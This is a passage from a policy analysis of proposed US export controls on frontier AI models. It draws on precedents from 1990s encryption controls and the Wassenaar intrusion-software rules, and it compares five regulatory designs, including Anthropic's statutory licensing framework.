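Michael's view matters for future cases because he is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, where he handles the government's relations with the laboratories. He did not clearly define cooperation, which could mean anything from repairing a dangerous flaw to accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the government is to use controls only as far as necessary for national security and foreign policy. But the act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company has few ways to prove that the government's stated reason for a control is not its real one.

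Critics already suspected other motives in June. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign use of AI than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Trump's executive order of 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, and argues that the letter imposed it anyway. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, objected to governing AI through ad hoc executive action.

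The outcome of the dispute gives some support to both sides. Anthropic fixed the bypass, the government lifted the restriction, and nothing public suggests that officials used the order to reopen the argument over military use. But the company's four commitments to the government went well beyond fixing the bypass. Although they may well improve security, the government obtained them from one company under threat of prosecution. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that without a shared standard for access, each laboratory has to negotiate alone and is easier to pressure.

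### Encryption in the 1990s

Michael cites the old encryption controls as a precedent, while Cody cites them as a failure. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Federal investigators investigated Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, for about three years after his free email encryption program spread abroad over the internet. Supporters then printed the program's code as a book, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions.

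In the meantime, companies sold weaker versions abroad. A typical export version of a web browser used 40-bit keys, which allow 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in about 13 days, and a hundred such computers would need about three hours. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, and trying them all would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

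Cody argues that restrictions on software fail because a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds. The argument holds for published or leaked weights, which resemble Zimmermann's program, but not for a closed model like Fable, which stayed on servers that Anthropic could shut off.

The weaker export versions are also a precedent for offering different models to different countries. In 2015, long after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, a flaw that endangered Americans as well. AI companies could avoid that problem, since a provider can retire a weaker hosted model without leaving copies in other people's software.

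The US government has restricted software before, but the courts never fully settled whether it could restrict publication. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protected encryption source code as speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final decision.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

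Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control exports of hacking tools in 2013, largely because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as programs designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections in order to extract data or make the computer run outside instructions. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate such programs, and the technology for developing them.

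When the Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that the definitions covered much of their ordinary work. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, use many of the same tools as criminals. An American researcher might also have needed a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign software company. Cody's account ends with the department withdrawing the proposal.

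In 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response from the controls. BIS brought a revised US rule into force in 2022, with a licence exception for most security work and tighter limits on sales to certain governments. Regulators can therefore make a control on hacking tools tolerable by exempting defenders and setting limits according to who the buyer is.

The same approach could apply to a model that both repairs and exploits flaws, as Fable did in Amazon's tests. But the process took nine years, and AI companies would replace their models many times in that period. Spyware companies also had few enough customers for a licensing officer to examine each one, which no official could do for everyone who opens an account with Anthropic.

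### Five designs and four users

A total ban would require a licence for any foreign access to a model, which is how Anthropic understood the June order. A control on weights would restrict copies of the model but not online use.

A ban on military end users would forbid sales to the armed forces and intelligence services of named countries. The rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June already works this way. Capability tiers would give close allies the best models and other countries weaker, delayed or more closely monitored ones. Chicago Policy Review compares these tiers to arms sales in which the United States keeps its most advanced equipment for itself.

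Under a statutory licensing system, Congress would write the rules in advance. Rozenshtein calls for meaningful standards and a defined process but does not draft them. Amodei would model the system on aviation safety. An independent evaluator would test powerful models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other risks. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

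Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. To prevent favouritism, it would require the agency to sue for a remedy, act only on listed violations, and hold equally capable models to the same standard. The rules would apply to releasing a model to anyone, so a model that passed could go abroad without a separate export licence unless Congress also required one.

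| Design | Chinese military institute with a downloaded model | Iran-linked account holder | Allied defence ministry | Foreign hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Keeps the model | Loses access only if the company identifies the user or closes the model to everyone | Needs a licence for any use | Needs a licence for any use |
| Weights only | Keeps the model | Not affected | Can use the model online, but needs a licence for its own copy | Can use the model online |
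| Ban on military end users | Keeps the model, but cannot lawfully buy American help with it | Barred if linked to the armed forces, but may hide the link | Not affected if its country is not named | Not affected |
| Capability tiers | Keeps the model | Barred, but may pose as a user in a permitted country | Gets a strong model on agreed terms | Depends on its country's tier |
| Statutory licence | Keeps the model | Faces safeguards that outsiders have tested | Gets any model that passes | Gets any model that passes |

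None of the designs would take the model away from the Chinese institute. A statutory licensing requirement could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model in future, but the institute could still download a Chinese one.

A total ban on one or two models may achieve little, as the case of the Iran-linked user shows. The June order would not have stopped the work on the naval handbooks, because the user relied on a weaker model than Fable, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Tiers would at least limit the benefit of a false address, since someone in Tehran who pretended to be in a country on a lower tier would get only that tier's model.

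An allied defence ministry often wants the weights on its own closed network, so a control on weights affects it more than it affects a hospital. Tiered access could suit the ministry better, but Chicago Policy Review argues that allies would need to know what determines their level of access, when Washington can reduce it, and what protects them from losing it suddenly. In return, they would accept common security standards and limits on sharing the technology with others. RUSI also asks how a country could challenge the tier it is given.

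A hospital does best under a ban on military end users, because the ban would not apply to it. Country tiers would make its access depend on its government's relations with Washington. A hospital in Nairobi might get a weaker model than one in Toronto, although neither is a threat.

A statutory licence would have changed the June dispute the most. Under Anthropic's framework, the government would have had to hold GPT-5.5 to the same standard as Fable if the two were equally capable, and persuade a court that Fable posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Because a lawsuit might take too long in an emergency, Anthropic suggests temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. Michael suspects that companies ask for regulation to keep rivals from getting ahead. The framework partly addresses this concern by exempting developers below certain thresholds, but a growing competitor would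 eventually face testing costs that Anthropic can already afford.

Anthropic's version also leaves out much of the military use that export controls are meant to prevent. Rocket guidance and naval targeting are not among its four risks, so a model could pass every test and still help the cell in Yemen. A ban on military end users would cover such buyers, but it would not stop a company from selling a dangerous model to civilians. Congress could adopt both, since Anthropic's version governs which models a company may release and the ban governs whom it may serve.
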